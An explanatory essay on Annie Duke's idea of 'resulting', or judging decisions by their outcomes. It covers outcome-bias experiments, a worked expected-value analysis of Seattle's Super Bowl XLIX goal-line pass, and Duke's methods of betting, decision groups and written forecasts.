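# Annie Duke on "resulting": judging decisions apart from their outcomes

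## What "resulting" means and where the idea comes from

Resulting is the habit of judging a decision by how it turned out. The word comes from poker. Annie Duke, an American author and consultant who played the game professionally for about two decades, brought it to general readers in *Thinking in Bets* (2018) and built on it in *How to Decide* (2020) and *Quit* (2022). She wants people to judge decision quality instead, meaning how good a choice was given what the decider knew, or could have found out, at the time.

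Duke (2018), in *Thinking in Bets*, introduces "resulting" with a pass that lost a Super Bowl and describes the error as a tendency "to equate the quality of a decision with the quality of its outcome". As evidence that the habit is general, she cites her consulting work. She asks executives to bring their best and worst decisions of the past year to a first meeting, and reports that they always bring their best and worst results. One chief executive named firing his company's president as his worst decision. The search for a successor had gone badly and sales were falling. Before the firing, though, the company had compared itself with its competitors, hired a coach for the president and considered splitting the job, and it had reason to think it could find someone better. The other executives in the room agreed that the decision was reasonable despite its result.

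Decisions and outcomes can each be good or bad, which gives four combinations. *Winning Isn't the Only Thing* (2026), a column for statisticians by Mark Otto and MinJae Lee in Amstat News, labels them as follows.

| | Good outcome | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Good decision** | Deserved win | Bad beat |
| **Bad decision** | Dumb luck | Just deserts |

In poker, a "bad beat" is the loss of a hand that the player was a strong favourite to win, and the case of the fired president is an example. Duke's example of dumb luck is a drunk driver who gets home safely. No sensible person would take the safe arrival as proof of a good decision, but people make that mistake in less obvious cases. Otto and Lee think dumb luck is the most harmful of the four combinations of decision and outcome because a bad decision is rewarded before anyone notices the flaw in it. A person who is resulting sees only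 two of the four, the deserved win and just deserts.

### Why poker teaches the distinction

Duke came to poker from graduate work in psychology at the University of Pennsylvania, where she studied how children learn their first language. In Nautilus' *The Resulting Fallacy Is Ruining Your Decisions* (2017), she describes this as a problem of learning from feedback in an uncertain system. In the early 1990s an illness kept her from interviewing for academic jobs, and her brother Howard Lederer, already a leading player, suggested poker as a way to earn money in the meantime. She won more than $4 million in tournaments, retired in 2012 and turned to consulting and writing. She completed her doctorate in 2023. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 112*, Duke counts the illness as luck, a word she uses for anything outside the decider's control that affects an outcome, including what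 other people do.

Chess contains very little luck by that definition. Both players see the whole board, and there are no dice or cards, so a player who loses can safely assume they made a bad move and look for it. In poker, each player holds cards the others can't see, and the next card off the deck is random. A player can make every choice correctly and still lose the hand, so they can't conclude from a loss alone that they played badly.

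Expected value gives a precise way to judge a decision apart from its outcome. It is the average of the possible results, each weighted by its probability. Suppose a player with two aces bets $100, all the money she has on the table, before the dealer turns over any shared cards, and one opponent with two sevens matches it. The aces win about 80% of the time. Ignoring the small forced bets, the expected value of betting is 0.8 × $100 − 0.2 × $100 = +$60, while folding has an expected value of $0. The bet is therefore right, even though it loses about one time in five. A player who started folding aces in this situation because of one loss would give up an average of $60 each time.

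Results are better evidence of a decision's quality when the decision is repeated. If the same player makes the same bet ten times, she has only about a 0.6% chance of ending up behind. Duke therefore limits her rule to small samples, since we can learn little about a driver from one car accident but a good deal from 15 in a year.

An opponent's cards are also a result, as the poker writer Matt Matros points out in Card Player's *Ignore the Results*. The player with the aces did not know that she was facing sevens. This hardly matters with aces, which are a heavy favourite over any other starting pair, but it matters in an example Matros gives. A player with two queens must pay $2,900 to compete for a pot of $5,100. He calls, and the opponent turns over an unfinished flush that the queens will usually beat, so the call looks excellent. But the player was betting against every hand the opponent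 might have held. If the queens win only 25% of the time against that whole range, the call has an expected value of 0.25 × $5,100 − 0.75 × $2,900 = −$900. Matros doubts even this figure, because anyone who estimates the range afterwards has already seen one hand in it. Even for an expert, then, separating a decision from its result is harder than the slogan makes it sound.

*Card Player*, a trade magazine, calls the error "results-oriented thinking". Lynch (2007) warned readers against it in *Avoid Being Results-Oriented*, published on 26 June. Matros returned to the subject in *Ignore the Results*, an undated column in volume 23, which the magazine's numbering places in 2010. Under *good plays with bad results and bad plays with good results*, he describes a hand that he won but, by his own account, played poorly. In his column in volume 27, from 2014, he calls the habit the biggest pitfall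 in the game. The idea was therefore in print among players more than ten years before *Thinking in Bets*. The evidence for the one-word term is Duke's own recollection that more experienced players warned her about "resulting" when she started.

### Outcome bias and hindsight bias

Psychologists had by then measured much the same thing under the name "outcome bias", the tendency to rate the same decision higher or lower according to how it turned out. Outcome bias is easy to confuse with hindsight bias, the tendency to think, once an outcome is known, that it was more foreseeable than it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated hindsight bias in 1975. Duke calls it the companion of resulting, and the chief executive in her example showed both when he thought that the firing was a mistake and that he should have known it would go wrong.

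In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), Baron and Hershey distinguished two ways that knowing about a bad outcome can lower someone's rating of a decision. It can do so indirectly, by making the outcome seem to have been likely all along (hindsight bias), or directly, even when the rater knows exactly how likely it was. To isolate the direct effect, Baron and Hershey told participants the probabilities.

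Baron and Hershey also conceded that outcomes are sometimes fair evidence, when the judge does not know what the decider knew. For example, a friend might go all in equally often as an 80% favourite and as a 20% underdog. If he reports only that he lost, the chance that he made the poor bet rises from 50% to 80%. Someone who saw the cards learns nothing about the quality of the bet from the loss. Baron and Hershey's participants were in that position, so the outcome should not have affected their judgments. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), a paper on testing decision-makers, likewise holds that outcomes can stand in for decision quality only under strong assumptions, for instance that deciders have proper incentives and enough information to learn the true probabilities.

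In the first of five experiments, 20 undergraduates rated medical decisions from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). One case described a 55-year-old man with chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. When the physician chose to operate and the man lived, the average rating was 0.85. When he died, it was −0.05. Across all the matched cases, ratings averaged 0.70 points higher when the outcome was good. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight participants whether the outcome should matter. Seven said no, but those seven still showed the bias.

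People judging a medical case might suspect that the doctor knew more than they were told, so the third experiment used a roulette wheel. Forty participants rated a man's choice on a scale from 30 to −30. When he gave up a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300, a gamble with an expected value of $240, they rated the choice 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. The gamble's outcome also affected their ratings when he took the $200 instead. They rated that choice 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

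The second experiment tested one explanation, that a death on the operating table draws attention to the arguments against operating, but the results only partly supported it. In the fourth experiment, participants who thought the outcome was irrelevant still rated a physician's likely future competence about 3 points higher on a 100-point scale after a success than after a failure.

The fifth is the most informative because the better decision-maker lost. Baron and Hershey asked 111 students whether they would let a classmate keep choosing card decks for both of them, with $20 each for a red card. In one version, the classmate first drew from a deck of unknown composition and then switched to an ordinary one. Switching was a mistake after a red card, which was evidence that the unknown deck held more reds, but sensible after a black card. When the classmate won both draws, 13 students became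 more willing to hand over the choice and 1 became less willing. When the classmate lost both, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

These were small groups of students at one university, and in the first four experiments each person saw both versions of a case. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart-surgery case online with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. Ratings of the physician's decision averaged 1.81 after success and 0.45 after failure, a gap of 1.10 standard deviations. When the patient made the decision, the gap was 0.77 standard deviations. The effect is plainly not an accident of the original sample. However, the replication covers only one scenario, and everyone in it was told an outcome, so it cannot show whether success raises ratings or failure lowers them.

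One of its findings complicates the word "bias". Only 44 of 705 respondents said that the outcome should not count, and even they rated successes higher, by 0.64 standard deviations, which contradicted their own standard. Most of the others endorsed using the outcome. They are mistaken by the standard of decision theory, but they are not breaking a rule they accept, and telling people to ignore outcomes will not help much if they see no reason to.

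Newer tests have had similar results. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) included Baron and Hershey's test in a survey of 2,058 American adults and found the effect, then found it again when the same people answered the same question some weeks later. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation* (van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues, 2025), 62 Dutch supervising doctors scored trainees' diagnostic reasoning in six invented cases that differed only in a final passage on how the patient fared. The average score was 6.26 when the patient recovered and 5.25 when the patient came to harm, on a scale where 6 is the lowest pass. About 97% of the supervisors' comments concerned the reasoning, so a trainee reading them would have had little sign that the outcome had affected the grade.

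Baron and Hershey did not test how people judge their own decisions. Memory may make those judgments harder. *'I would not have done that'* (Sawa, Cremer and colleagues, 2026) found in three experiments with 500 participants that people selectively forget their own unsuccessful guesses within minutes, without noticing.

All of this concerns ratings and recollections. The best evidence on whether resulting also changes what experienced people do comes from sport. *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked* (Lefgren, Platt and Price, 2011) first studied American football coaches, and its journal version turned to professional basketball. Price explains in *The Blame Game*, in Behavioral Scientist, that teams that lose by one point and teams that win by one point have nearly identical records over the five games before and the five after, so such a close result carries almost no information about the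 team. In data from more than 20,000 games, coaches were still 17% more likely to change their starting line-up after a close loss than after a close win. They even reacted to how accurately the other team shot free throws, which they cannot control.

The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. BYU News' *“Moral victories” might spare you from losing again*, a release from the economists' university, reports that coaches changed their line-ups after a quarter of narrow wins and a third of narrow losses, a bigger gap than 17%. It estimates that the pattern leads to about one extra defeat per team each season. Meier, Flepp and Franck (2023), in *Replication*, confirmed the pattern in men's professional basketball and also found it in women's professional basketball, college basketball and professional football. The journal version of *Replication* adds that it has weakened over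 time in some instances. A coach who expects the owners to judge him by results might change the line-up to protect his job, in which case the resulting is at least partly the owners'.

### Every decision as a bet

Duke's argument against resulting is part of a wider claim that every decision is a bet on one's beliefs. Someone who accepts a job, for example, stakes time and income on a belief about how it will go, and gives up whatever the alternatives would have brought. If decisions are bets, then resulting is a mistake, because the quality of a bet depends on its stakes and odds when it is made.

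Eric-Jan Wagenmakers, a professor of psychological methods at the University of Amsterdam, agrees with nearly all of this but objects that it is old. In Bayesian Spectacles' *Book Review of “Thinking in Bets”, Part 1 of 2*, he complains that Duke never mentions the statistician Dennis Lindley, who wrote in *Making Decisions* (1985) that "life is a gamble". He also quotes the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who wrote in 1926 that whenever we go to the station we are betting that a train will run. Lindley and Ramsey both belong to the Bayesian tradition, which treats probabilities as degrees of belief and revises them by a fixed rule as evidence comes in. To the best of Wagenmakers's knowledge, Duke's book never uses the word "Bayesian".

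Duke had other predecessors. Baron and Hershey open their paper with a passage from the *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662 against judging acts by their outcomes, and a quotation from the psychologist Ward Edwards. Edwards wrote in 1984, "A decision is therefore a bet", and called the point elementary. Swedroe, in *Lessons From A Poker Player*, quotes Nassim Nicholas Taleb's statement in *Fooled by Randomness* that "the quality of a decision cannot be solely judged based on its outcome".

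This criticism of Duke has limited force. Wagenmakers grants that a bestseller cannot include a full literature review. Duke credits poker players with the word, names the psychologists she relies on and lists further reading, and a popular book hardly needs to trace the full history of an idea its author does not claim to have invented. The omission does matter in practice, though. A reader who accepts that beliefs are bets will want to know how far to revise a belief after a bad outcome, and Lindley's tradition has a rule for that. Drawing on that tradition might also have prevented an error that Wagenmakers points out. Duke wrongly likens the p-value to a scientist's declared confidence in a result, when it is the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if there were no real effect.

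## How to judge a past decision: the Super Bowl XLIX pass

Duke's best-known example of resulting is one play from Super Bowl XLIX, American football's championship game, which the Seattle Seahawks lost 28–24 to the New England Patriots on 1 February 2015. Seattle trailed by four points in the last minute and had the ball one yard from the goal line. Kicking a field goal would have earned only three points, so Seattle needed a touchdown, which meant getting the ball across that line. It was second down, meaning Seattle had used one of its four attempts and had at most three left, with 26 seconds to play and one timeout to stop the clock.

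Nearly everyone expected the quarterback, Russell Wilson, to hand the ball to Marshawn Lynch, one of the best runners in the league. Pete Carroll, Seattle's head coach, and his assistant Darrell Bevell instead chose a slant, a short pass to a receiver cutting towards the middle of the field. Malcolm Butler, a New England defender, intercepted the ball, which decided the game. Several newspapers called the pass the worst call in Super Bowl history. Duke disagrees, saying of Carroll, "He made a good-quality decision that got a bad result."

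To show that the critics were resulting, Duke asks readers to imagine that Wilson had completed the pass, and predicts that headlines would have called the play brilliant. A psychologist writing in The Conversation describes a real comparison from the same game. With six seconds left in the first half, Carroll turned down a safe field goal and had Wilson throw for a touchdown. The television announcers questioned that choice too, but it worked, and Carroll got credit for a "gutsy" call.

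Some of the criticism did not depend on the result, though. Feldscher's *How the most infamous play call in Super Bowl history* (2026) quotes a 2023 interview in which Lynch said the call shocked everyone in the huddle except Wilson. Lynch was recalling this eight years later, but an objection formed before the ball is thrown cannot be resulting. Duke has also told The 33rd Team, a football site, that nobody would have called it the worst play in Super Bowl history if Carroll had lost by handing the ball to Lynch twice. That is probably true, but two failed runs would also have lost the game, so the difference in blame would come partly from how unusual the choice was.

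### The clock argument

The case for passing depends on the clock, which stops after an incomplete pass but keeps running when defenders tackle a runner in bounds.

If Seattle runs on second down and fails to score, it must use its timeout. It then more or less has to pass on third down, because after another failed run the players probably wouldn't have time to line up again. If Seattle instead throws an incomplete pass on second down, the clock stops with about 20 seconds left and Seattle keeps its timeout. It can then run on third down, call the timeout and run again on fourth. New England also has to guard against both a run and a pass on third down. An article in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, uses a decision tree of these options to conclude that the pass was right. However, it leaves out interceptions and fumbles (a runner dropping the ball), so it doesn't show whether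 the extra flexibility was worth the risk.

Carroll had a plan of this kind. According to *What went wrong on the Seahawks' final play?*, he said that night that New England's defenders on the field were a bad matchup for a Seattle run, so the pass was "to kind of waste that play" before running on third and fourth down. *Pete Carroll concedes 'worst result of a call ever'* reports that four days later he added that he had not wanted to leave New England's quarterback, Tom Brady, time to respond. In Grantland's *Super Bowl Wrap-up*, Bill Barnwell doubts the first explanation, because Wilson could have thrown the ball into the ground if Seattle had really wanted to waste a play.

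Seattle was also short of time partly because of its own choices. *Why did Seahawks take so long before second down* reports that Lynch was down at the one-yard line with 1:02 left, and the team let more than half a minute pass before the next play. It had already used two timeouts on the drive. The analyst Sandy Weil said at a 2016 conference that Seattle lost the game when it wasted those timeouts, not when it threw the pass (NESN, *NFL Analytics Experts Break Down Seahawks’ Infamous Pass In Super Bowl XLIX*, 2016).

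### Checking Duke's figures

To support her verdict, Duke writes that teams attempted 66 passes from the one-yard line that season without an interception, and that the interception rate over the previous fifteen seasons was about 2%. Barnwell counts 108 such passes before the Super Bowl, and Keith Goldner, chief analyst at the statistics site numberFire, counts 115. Both report 66 touchdowns, so Duke seems to have given the number of touchdowns as the number of attempts. The error does not weaken her case, since no interceptions in 108 passes is better evidence of safety than none in 66. But it is still weak evidence, because even if the long-run interception rate were 1.9%, there would be about a one-in-eight chance of seeing no interceptions in 108 passes.

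The long-run interception rate matters more, and it is less favourable to Duke. Goldner's *There Was a 3.1% Chance of an Interception* puts it at 3.1%, using seasons since 2000. In Barnwell's five-year figures, 1.9% of passes led to a turnover (loss of the ball to the other team), which is closer to Duke's 2%.

Both analysts thought Seattle should have run, but neither thought the pass was the worst call ever. Barnwell calls it "a bad decision with a horrific, life-changing outcome". Goldner estimates that running would have raised Seattle's chance of winning by about 5.6%, but in his earlier numberFire article, *The Seattle Seahawks' Passing Decision*, 5.6 is the gap between the success rates of runs (53.9%) and passes (48.3%) from the one-yard line. The comparison covers single plays and leaves out what Seattle could do on its remaining downs, which is central to the clock argument.

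Duke also names two analysts, Benjamin Morris and Brian Burke, as having defended the call convincingly. Morris did. The Conversation's summary of his work is that the pass slightly raised Seattle's chance of winning, and that the real mistake was made by New England's coach, Bill Belichick, who did not call a timeout to save time for Brady. Burke is a less reliable ally. Vikings Territory's *Super Bowl XLIX Thoughts and Why Judging a Call is More Complicated* quotes him explaining the clock argument in 2015, but adds that his own model disagreed with passing. In 2016 he said flatly, "They shouldn't have passed." His reason was that passes bring more penalties against the attacking team, and such a penalty would have moved Seattle back to the 11-yard line, while one against the defence would have gained it only inches. (A later line in NESN's article has his simulator preferring the pass,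 which contradicts the remarks it quotes.)

### Working through the three downs

The fair comparison is between whole plans, and league averages are enough for a rough one. In Barnwell's five-year figures, runs from the one-yard line scored 54.1% of the time and lost the ball 1.5% of the time. The other 44.4% were stopped short. Passes scored 50.1% of the time and lost the ball 1.9% of the time. Goldner's figures add a 4.4% chance of a sack, in which defenders tackle the quarterback before he throws and the clock keeps running. The remaining 43.6% of passes fell incomplete. The comparison also assumes that a touchdown wins the game and that a failed third-down run without a timeout ends it.

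After an incomplete pass on second down, Seattle can run twice, and scores with probability 0.541 + 0.444 × 0.541 = 78.1%. After a failed run or a sack, it has no timeout and does best to pass on third down, then run on fourth if the pass falls incomplete. That gives 0.501 + 0.436 × 0.541 = 73.7%. The two plans then come out as follows:

- **Pass first:** 0.501 + 0.436 × 0.781 + 0.044 × 0.737 = 87.4%
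- **Run first:** 0.541 + 0.444 × 0.737 = 86.8%

Passing first wins about one extra game in 170. As the table shows, that advantage disappears if the interception rate is Goldner's 3.1% instead of 1.9%.

| Plan | Interceptions at 1.9% | Interceptions at 3.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Pass first, then run | 87.4% | 86.4% |
| Run first, then pass | 86.8% | 86.5% |
| Run twice only | 78.1% | 78.1% |
| Run three times, if time allowed | 88.8% | 88.8% |

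The popular advice to hand the ball to Lynch twice is clearly worse than either plan that includes a pass. Some defenders of the call exaggerated its merits by comparing it only with that advice. Vikings Territory, for example, gives Seattle a 93.5% chance if it passes and then runs twice, against 90.8% if it only runs twice. But Seattle could also have run first and passed on third down, so the real choice was when to pass. If Seattle had left itself time for three runs, running every time would have been best (last row), which supports Weil's view that the bigger mistakes came earlier.

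These figures leave out Burke's penalties and the yards lost in a sack, both of which count against passing first. They also leave out the defence's advantage when it knows on third down that a pass is coming, which counts in favour of passing first. Each of these could easily be larger than the gap between the plans.

Anderson, in *Should the Seahawks Have Run?* (2026), reaches a similar result with a Markov decision process, a method that values each situation by the best choices still available from it. In his model, Seattle scores 84.30% of the time if it passes first and 84.15% if it runs first. He assumes rather than estimates that a run scores 60% of the time and a pass 45%, with a 5% chance of an interception. He writes that running becomes better once the interception rate reaches 7 or 8%, but the values in his own table put that point at about 5.3%. His conclusion that the pass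 was narrowly better is therefore more sensitive to the interception rate than he suggests.

A simpler model gives the opposite order. Princeton CITP's *In Partial Defense of the Seahawks' Play Calling* assumes that a Lynch run scores 85% of the time, and finds that running, then passing, then running is best, at 98.06% compared with 97.90% for passing first. The two results are compatible, because with the league averages above, running first is better than passing first once a run scores more than about two-thirds of the time. The better call therefore depends on how likely a Lynch run was to score against this particular defence.

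### The teams on the field

Barnwell's verdict rests on this point. He concedes that running and passing are about equal by league averages, but notes that Seattle ranked second in the league at running when it needed only a yard or two, and New England ranked last at stopping such runs. Vikings Territory replies that those rankings come mostly from plays elsewhere on the field, where the defence lines up differently. Lynch's record supports either side, depending on which plays one counts. Over three seasons he succeeded on 69% of runs when he needed one yard anywhere on the field, which would make the two plans about equal. From the opponent's one-yard line he scored on 5 of 12, which would favour passing first by about a point, but both samples are too small to settle the question.

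New England had also set up to stop a run. PFF's film study, *Analysis Notebook*, counts eight defenders at the line and a ninth just behind them watching for Lynch, but still favors a run. Ernie Adams, then New England's director of football research, told CBS News in 2026 that a run would have met an unblocked defender. Adams has an interest in praising his team's preparation, but Belichick said much the same within days of the game, according to Larry Brown Sports.

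Another defence of the call comes from game theory. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Game Theory at the One Yard Line* (2015) quotes the economist Justin Wolfers, who argued in the New York Times that Carroll's choice should have been partly random, because a predictable team is easy to stop. Suppose, for illustration, that a run scores 40% of the time against a defence set for the run and 70% against one set for the pass, while a pass scores 60% against the run defence and 40% against the pass defence. A team that always runs will soon face a defence set for the run and score 40% of the time. A team that randomly runs 40% of the time and passes 60% will score 52% of the time whatever the defence does. John Urschel, who played in the league while studying for a mathematics doctorate, made the same point to Burke at the 2016 conference. On this view, we should judge the team's mix of runs and passes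 rather than any single pass.

A reader commenting on Princeton CITP's article objected that keeping opponents guessing matters less when the season is about to end. The reader is right about reputation, since Seattle had no later games in which to benefit from having passed. But Wolfers's argument applies even to a single play, as long as the opponent is trying to predict it.

The Final Wager's *Super Bowl XLIX and the danger of oversimplifying game theory* (2015) raises a better objection. "Pass" covers many plays, and Seattle chose one that sent the ball towards the crowded middle of the field. A throw to the back corner of the end zone would also have exploited a defence set for the run, with less risk of an interception. If it was as likely to score, no sensible mix of plays would include the slant. That condition is doubtful, since Vikings Territory regards throws to the corner as low-percentage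 plays and slants like this one as high-percentage ones. Still, the objection is about this particular pass rather than passing in general, and league averages are least informative about the particular pass.

### How much the outcome should count

When the odds are known, seeing one result doesn't help us judge a choice. In an example from Econlib (2015), a child trying to guess a teacher's number makes a guess with a 10% chance of winning when another guess would have had an 80% chance. He wins, but he still made a bad choice.

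Nobody knew the odds of the slant that precisely, so its result is some evidence about them. If a 2% and an 8% risk of interception seemed equally likely beforehand, 100 passes at each risk would produce 2 and 8 interceptions. Only 2 of those 10 come from the lower risk, so an interception reduces the chance that the risk was 2% from 50% to 20%. A completed or incomplete pass would have raised it only to about 52%. The risk affects the verdict on the call because, with the league averages above, passing first is better at 2% and about three points worse at 8%.

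The size of the revision depends on how much one knew beforehand. Someone who was 90% confident in the lower risk, based on fifteen seasons of records, would still be 69% confident after the interception. Both calculations use Bayes' rule, which lets a result change a belief without settling it. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Should We Base Moral Judgments on Intentions or Outcomes?* similarly concludes that judging by outcomes can be the best way to improve performance, but that expected value is the better standard when prior knowledge is strong or the downsides of repeated trial and error are too great.

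Outsiders did not know everything Carroll had seen in practice, so they could also treat the interception as a clue to what he knew. Baron and Hershey conceded that this use of outcomes is fair, and they add that it matters most when deciders have a motive to mislead their evaluators. They also allow that an outcome can help someone estimate the odds in similar cases later, so the interception should make a coach somewhat warier of calling that slant again. But Carroll did not have that improved estimate at the time, so it does not make his decision a bad one.

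Psychologists have disputed how far this defence of outcomes goes. Hershey and Baron (1992), in *Judgment by outcomes*, asked when judging decisions by their outcomes is justified. According to Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, they criticised research on the habit for failing to establish that it is a bias. Lipshitz replied that their criticism relied on a probabilistic form of affirming the consequent, the fallacy of concluding that a bad result must come from a bad decision because bad decisions cause bad results. That conclusion doesn't follow deductively, but a bad result can still be evidence of a bad decision, provided one also counts how often good decisions end badly, as the interception example does.

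Duke says Carroll "got unlucky". In Bayesian Spectacles' *Book Review of “Thinking in Bets”, Part 2 of 2*, Wagenmakers asks what that can mean. Duke pictures the future as the branches of a tree, with thicker branches being more probable, and the present as a chainsaw that removes every branch except the one that happens. Wagenmakers prefers the image of a film. He argues that if someone could rebuild the stadium atom by atom and replay the scene, Butler would intercept the pass again, since quantum effects are very unlikely to change the result. In his view, the play involved chance only because people's knowledge of it was incomplete, and hindsight bias comes from forgetting how little they knew a few seconds earlier.

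Duke's distinction still holds if one accepts this, because a decision can be good given what the decider knew even if its result was already fixed. But calling Seattle "unlucky" then partly means that New England knew things Seattle did not. Butler had faced the same play in practice and given up a touchdown on it, as *Malcolm Butler I knew what was going to happen* reports. His coaches sent him in late, after they saw three receivers in Seattle's huddle, according to *Malcolm Butler a late substitution on game winner*. PFF adds that his teammate Brandon Browner held up the receiver who was supposed to block Butler's path, and that Butler was already moving before the intended receiver made his cut. An interception must have looked more likely than 2 or 3% to the New England coaches.

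Seattle could have learned some of this before the game. It could not have known how Butler's practice had gone, but it could have studied its own habits, as New England did. PFF notes that Seattle had used this formation only twice before in short yardage that season, yet its choice of play from it was still predictable. Decision quality includes what the decider could have found out, so failing to study those habits is a fairer criticism of Carroll than not giving the ball to Lynch. How serious it is depends on how risky his staff thought the slant was before the snap, which a written forecast would have recorded.

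## How to make and review decisions: bets, groups and written forecasts

Duke designed her procedures to produce a written forecast. The decision-maker states her confidence in a belief as a number, lets other people test her reasoning, compares the options, writes down what she expects, and reviews that record once she knows the result.

### "Wanna bet?"

On the careers podcast How to be Awesome at Your Job, Duke imagines announcing that *Citizen Kane* won the Oscar for Best Picture, which actually went to *How Green Was My Valley*. If someone replies "Wanna bet?", she has to ask what that person might know that she doesn't, and why she might be wrong. She can then replace "I'm sure" with something like "I'm 80% sure", or with a range. Duke says that "30% to 50%" is rough but still better than 0% to 100%.

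A bet can test how confident someone is in a claim. Suppose a friend asks the person making the claim to risk $80 to win $20. If p is her probability of being right, the bet's expected value in dollars is 20p − 80(1 − p), which is positive only when p is above 80%. She should accept if she is sure, so hesitating may mean she is less confident than she said.

She may also refuse because she can't spare $80, or because she would mind losing it far more than she would enjoy winning $20. If the stake is only a few cents, the bet isn't worth the trouble of settling, and accepting it would also prove little.

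The offer to bet is also evidence that she is wrong. Suppose she is 80% sure, and her friend would offer a bet 90% of the time when she is wrong but only 30% of the time when she is right. In 100 such conversations, he offers a bet in 24 of the 80 where she is right and 18 of the 20 where she is wrong. Once he offers, her chance of being right is therefore 24 in 42, or 57%. She can sensibly refuse even if she didn't exaggerate her confidence, so a refusal is a reason to ask her for a percentage, not proof that she was bluffing.

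Duke uses science as her model for stating uncertainty and likens confidence intervals to "declaring ranges of plausible alternatives". Wagenmakers again corrects her, replying in Bayesian Spectacles that only a Bayesian analysis gives such ranges. A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated studies, but that doesn't make the true value 95% likely to lie in the interval from any one study. Someone who says a repair will cost $300 to $500 is making a claim about how likely the cost is to fall in that particular range, and should add how sure she is. Wagenmakers also complains that researchers often use a p-value of .03 to silence reviewers, which is the black-and-white thinking Duke wants to cure. Her advice still holds, but conventional statistics are a poor model for it.

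Duke suggests in *Thinking in Bets* that scientists might be more accurate if they had to bet on whether results would replicate, meaning hold up when someone repeats the study. Wagenmakers traces the idea to the mathematician Augustus De Morgan. In *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research* (2015), Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues tried it on 44 psychology studies. Researchers traded contracts that paid out only if a finding replicated, so the price was the group's estimate of the chance that it would. The market predicted replication better than a survey of the same traders.

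*Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) reports results for 40 of those studies. The market was on the right side of 50% for 28 of them (70%) and the survey average for 23 (58%). Only 15 of the 40 findings replicated, so someone who predicted failure every time would have been right about 25, two more than the survey average and three fewer than the market.

The results are better across the four projects that Gordon and colleagues pooled. Of 103 findings, 49% replicated. The markets predicted 73% of the outcomes correctly and the surveys 66%, though the surveys did as well as the markets in two of the four projects. Both methods were too optimistic, with an average market price of 63%. Replication Index's *Predicting Replication Outcomes* (2021) reports that the markets were right about 28 of the 31 findings they expected to fail, but only 47 of the 72 they expected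 to succeed.

A newer test gave weaker results. In *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026) found that traders expected 70% of 28 classic findings to replicate, and 57% did. The correlation with the outcomes was 0.43 for market prices and 0.26 for survey answers. Both figures are very uncertain because there were only 28 studies.

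Most of the useful information, then, was already in the probabilities that researchers stated without betting. The markets' small advantage can't be attributed to money alone, because traders also saw the current price and had up to two weeks to act on it. A market also pools the judgments of dozens of people, while "Wanna bet?" usually involves two. These studies support asking several people for probabilities more clearly than they support betting.

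### Decision groups

Duke thinks people notice bias in others more easily than in themselves, so she recommends a decision group. It needs at least three members, two to disagree and one to referee, a rule she takes from the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock. Members agree in advance to aim for accuracy instead of trying to prove themselves right, to welcome dissent, and to hold each other accountable for both. If a member says "I was wrong to hire him", another should ask whether the decision was wrong or only the result. Members earn approval by admitting mistakes, giving credit and changing their minds. These changes are often small, such as going from 80% to 72% sure.

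Decision-makers also have to explain their choices. Duke accepts intuition as a tool but not "my gut told me so" as a reason. When she began teaching poker seminars around 2004, she found that she couldn't justify some of her habitual plays, and she changed them.

An outsider can also see options that the decision-maker has stopped considering. On The Jim Rutt Show, Duke describes someone who thought they had to sign a contract immediately or wait 12 months. She asked whether they could sign immediately and start in six months. She knew less about the business than they did, but she had no stake in the negotiation so far.

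For the group's working rules Duke adapts the norms of science set out by the sociologist Robert Merton. As *Annie Duke's Thinking in Bets*, a review by a blogger named Paul, and Wharton Magazine summarise them, they come to this:

- **Share the data.** Members give the group all the relevant information.
- **Judge impartially.** A claim meets the same standard whoever makes it.
- **Stay disinterested.** Members guard against wanting a particular answer, partly by not knowing the outcome.
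- **Be sceptical.** Members look for reasons that a view might be wrong, including their own.

To stay disinterested, a player asking about a hand describes it only up to the decision, leaving out who won and what she thinks of her own play. Duke told a Wharton conference in 2019 that she learned more from her mentors once she gave them only the facts.

The experiments on outcome bias support withholding the result from advisers, because the outcome swayed even people who said it shouldn't count. An adviser who hasn't heard the result can't be swayed by it. But when nobody knew the odds, as with the Super Bowl interception, the result can be evidence about the decision, and withholding it leaves that evidence out. A group can avoid both problems by giving its verdict before it hears the result.

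Group members should also give their opinions before they hear anyone else's. In an interview with a16z, the podcast of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Duke says that people who ask for feedback nearly always state their own view first. She prefers members to rate the options from 0 to 5 before they meet, so that they can spend the meeting on their widest disagreements. Her interviewer, Jeff Jordan, used to give each colleague an imaginary $1 million to divide among 12 ideas. Members don't have to persuade each other in the discussion that follows, because a group can make a decision without agreeing on it.

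Separate ratings help preserve the accuracy a group gains from independent judgments. If three people are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 78.4% of the time. If two of them adopt the first speaker's view, the majority is right only 70% of the time. Members also need to know something about the subject, because if all three are right only 40% of the time, even with independent errors, the majority is right 35.2% of the time.

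This last result is relevant to Wagenmakers's other objection. Duke praises Heterodox Academy, an organisation that promotes diversity of viewpoints in universities, and tells podcast listeners to divide their news evenly between left and right. Wagenmakers answers that learning from opponents works only if they have some knowledge and argue in good faith. A school board, he says, shouldn't ask McDonald's about children's diets. He is right about the condition, but he also says that academics' rejection of conservative policies should worry conservatives and not academia, which comes close to judging a view by who holds it. An even split between parties doesn't guarantee that dissenters know about the question, so a group would do better to choose them for that knowledge.

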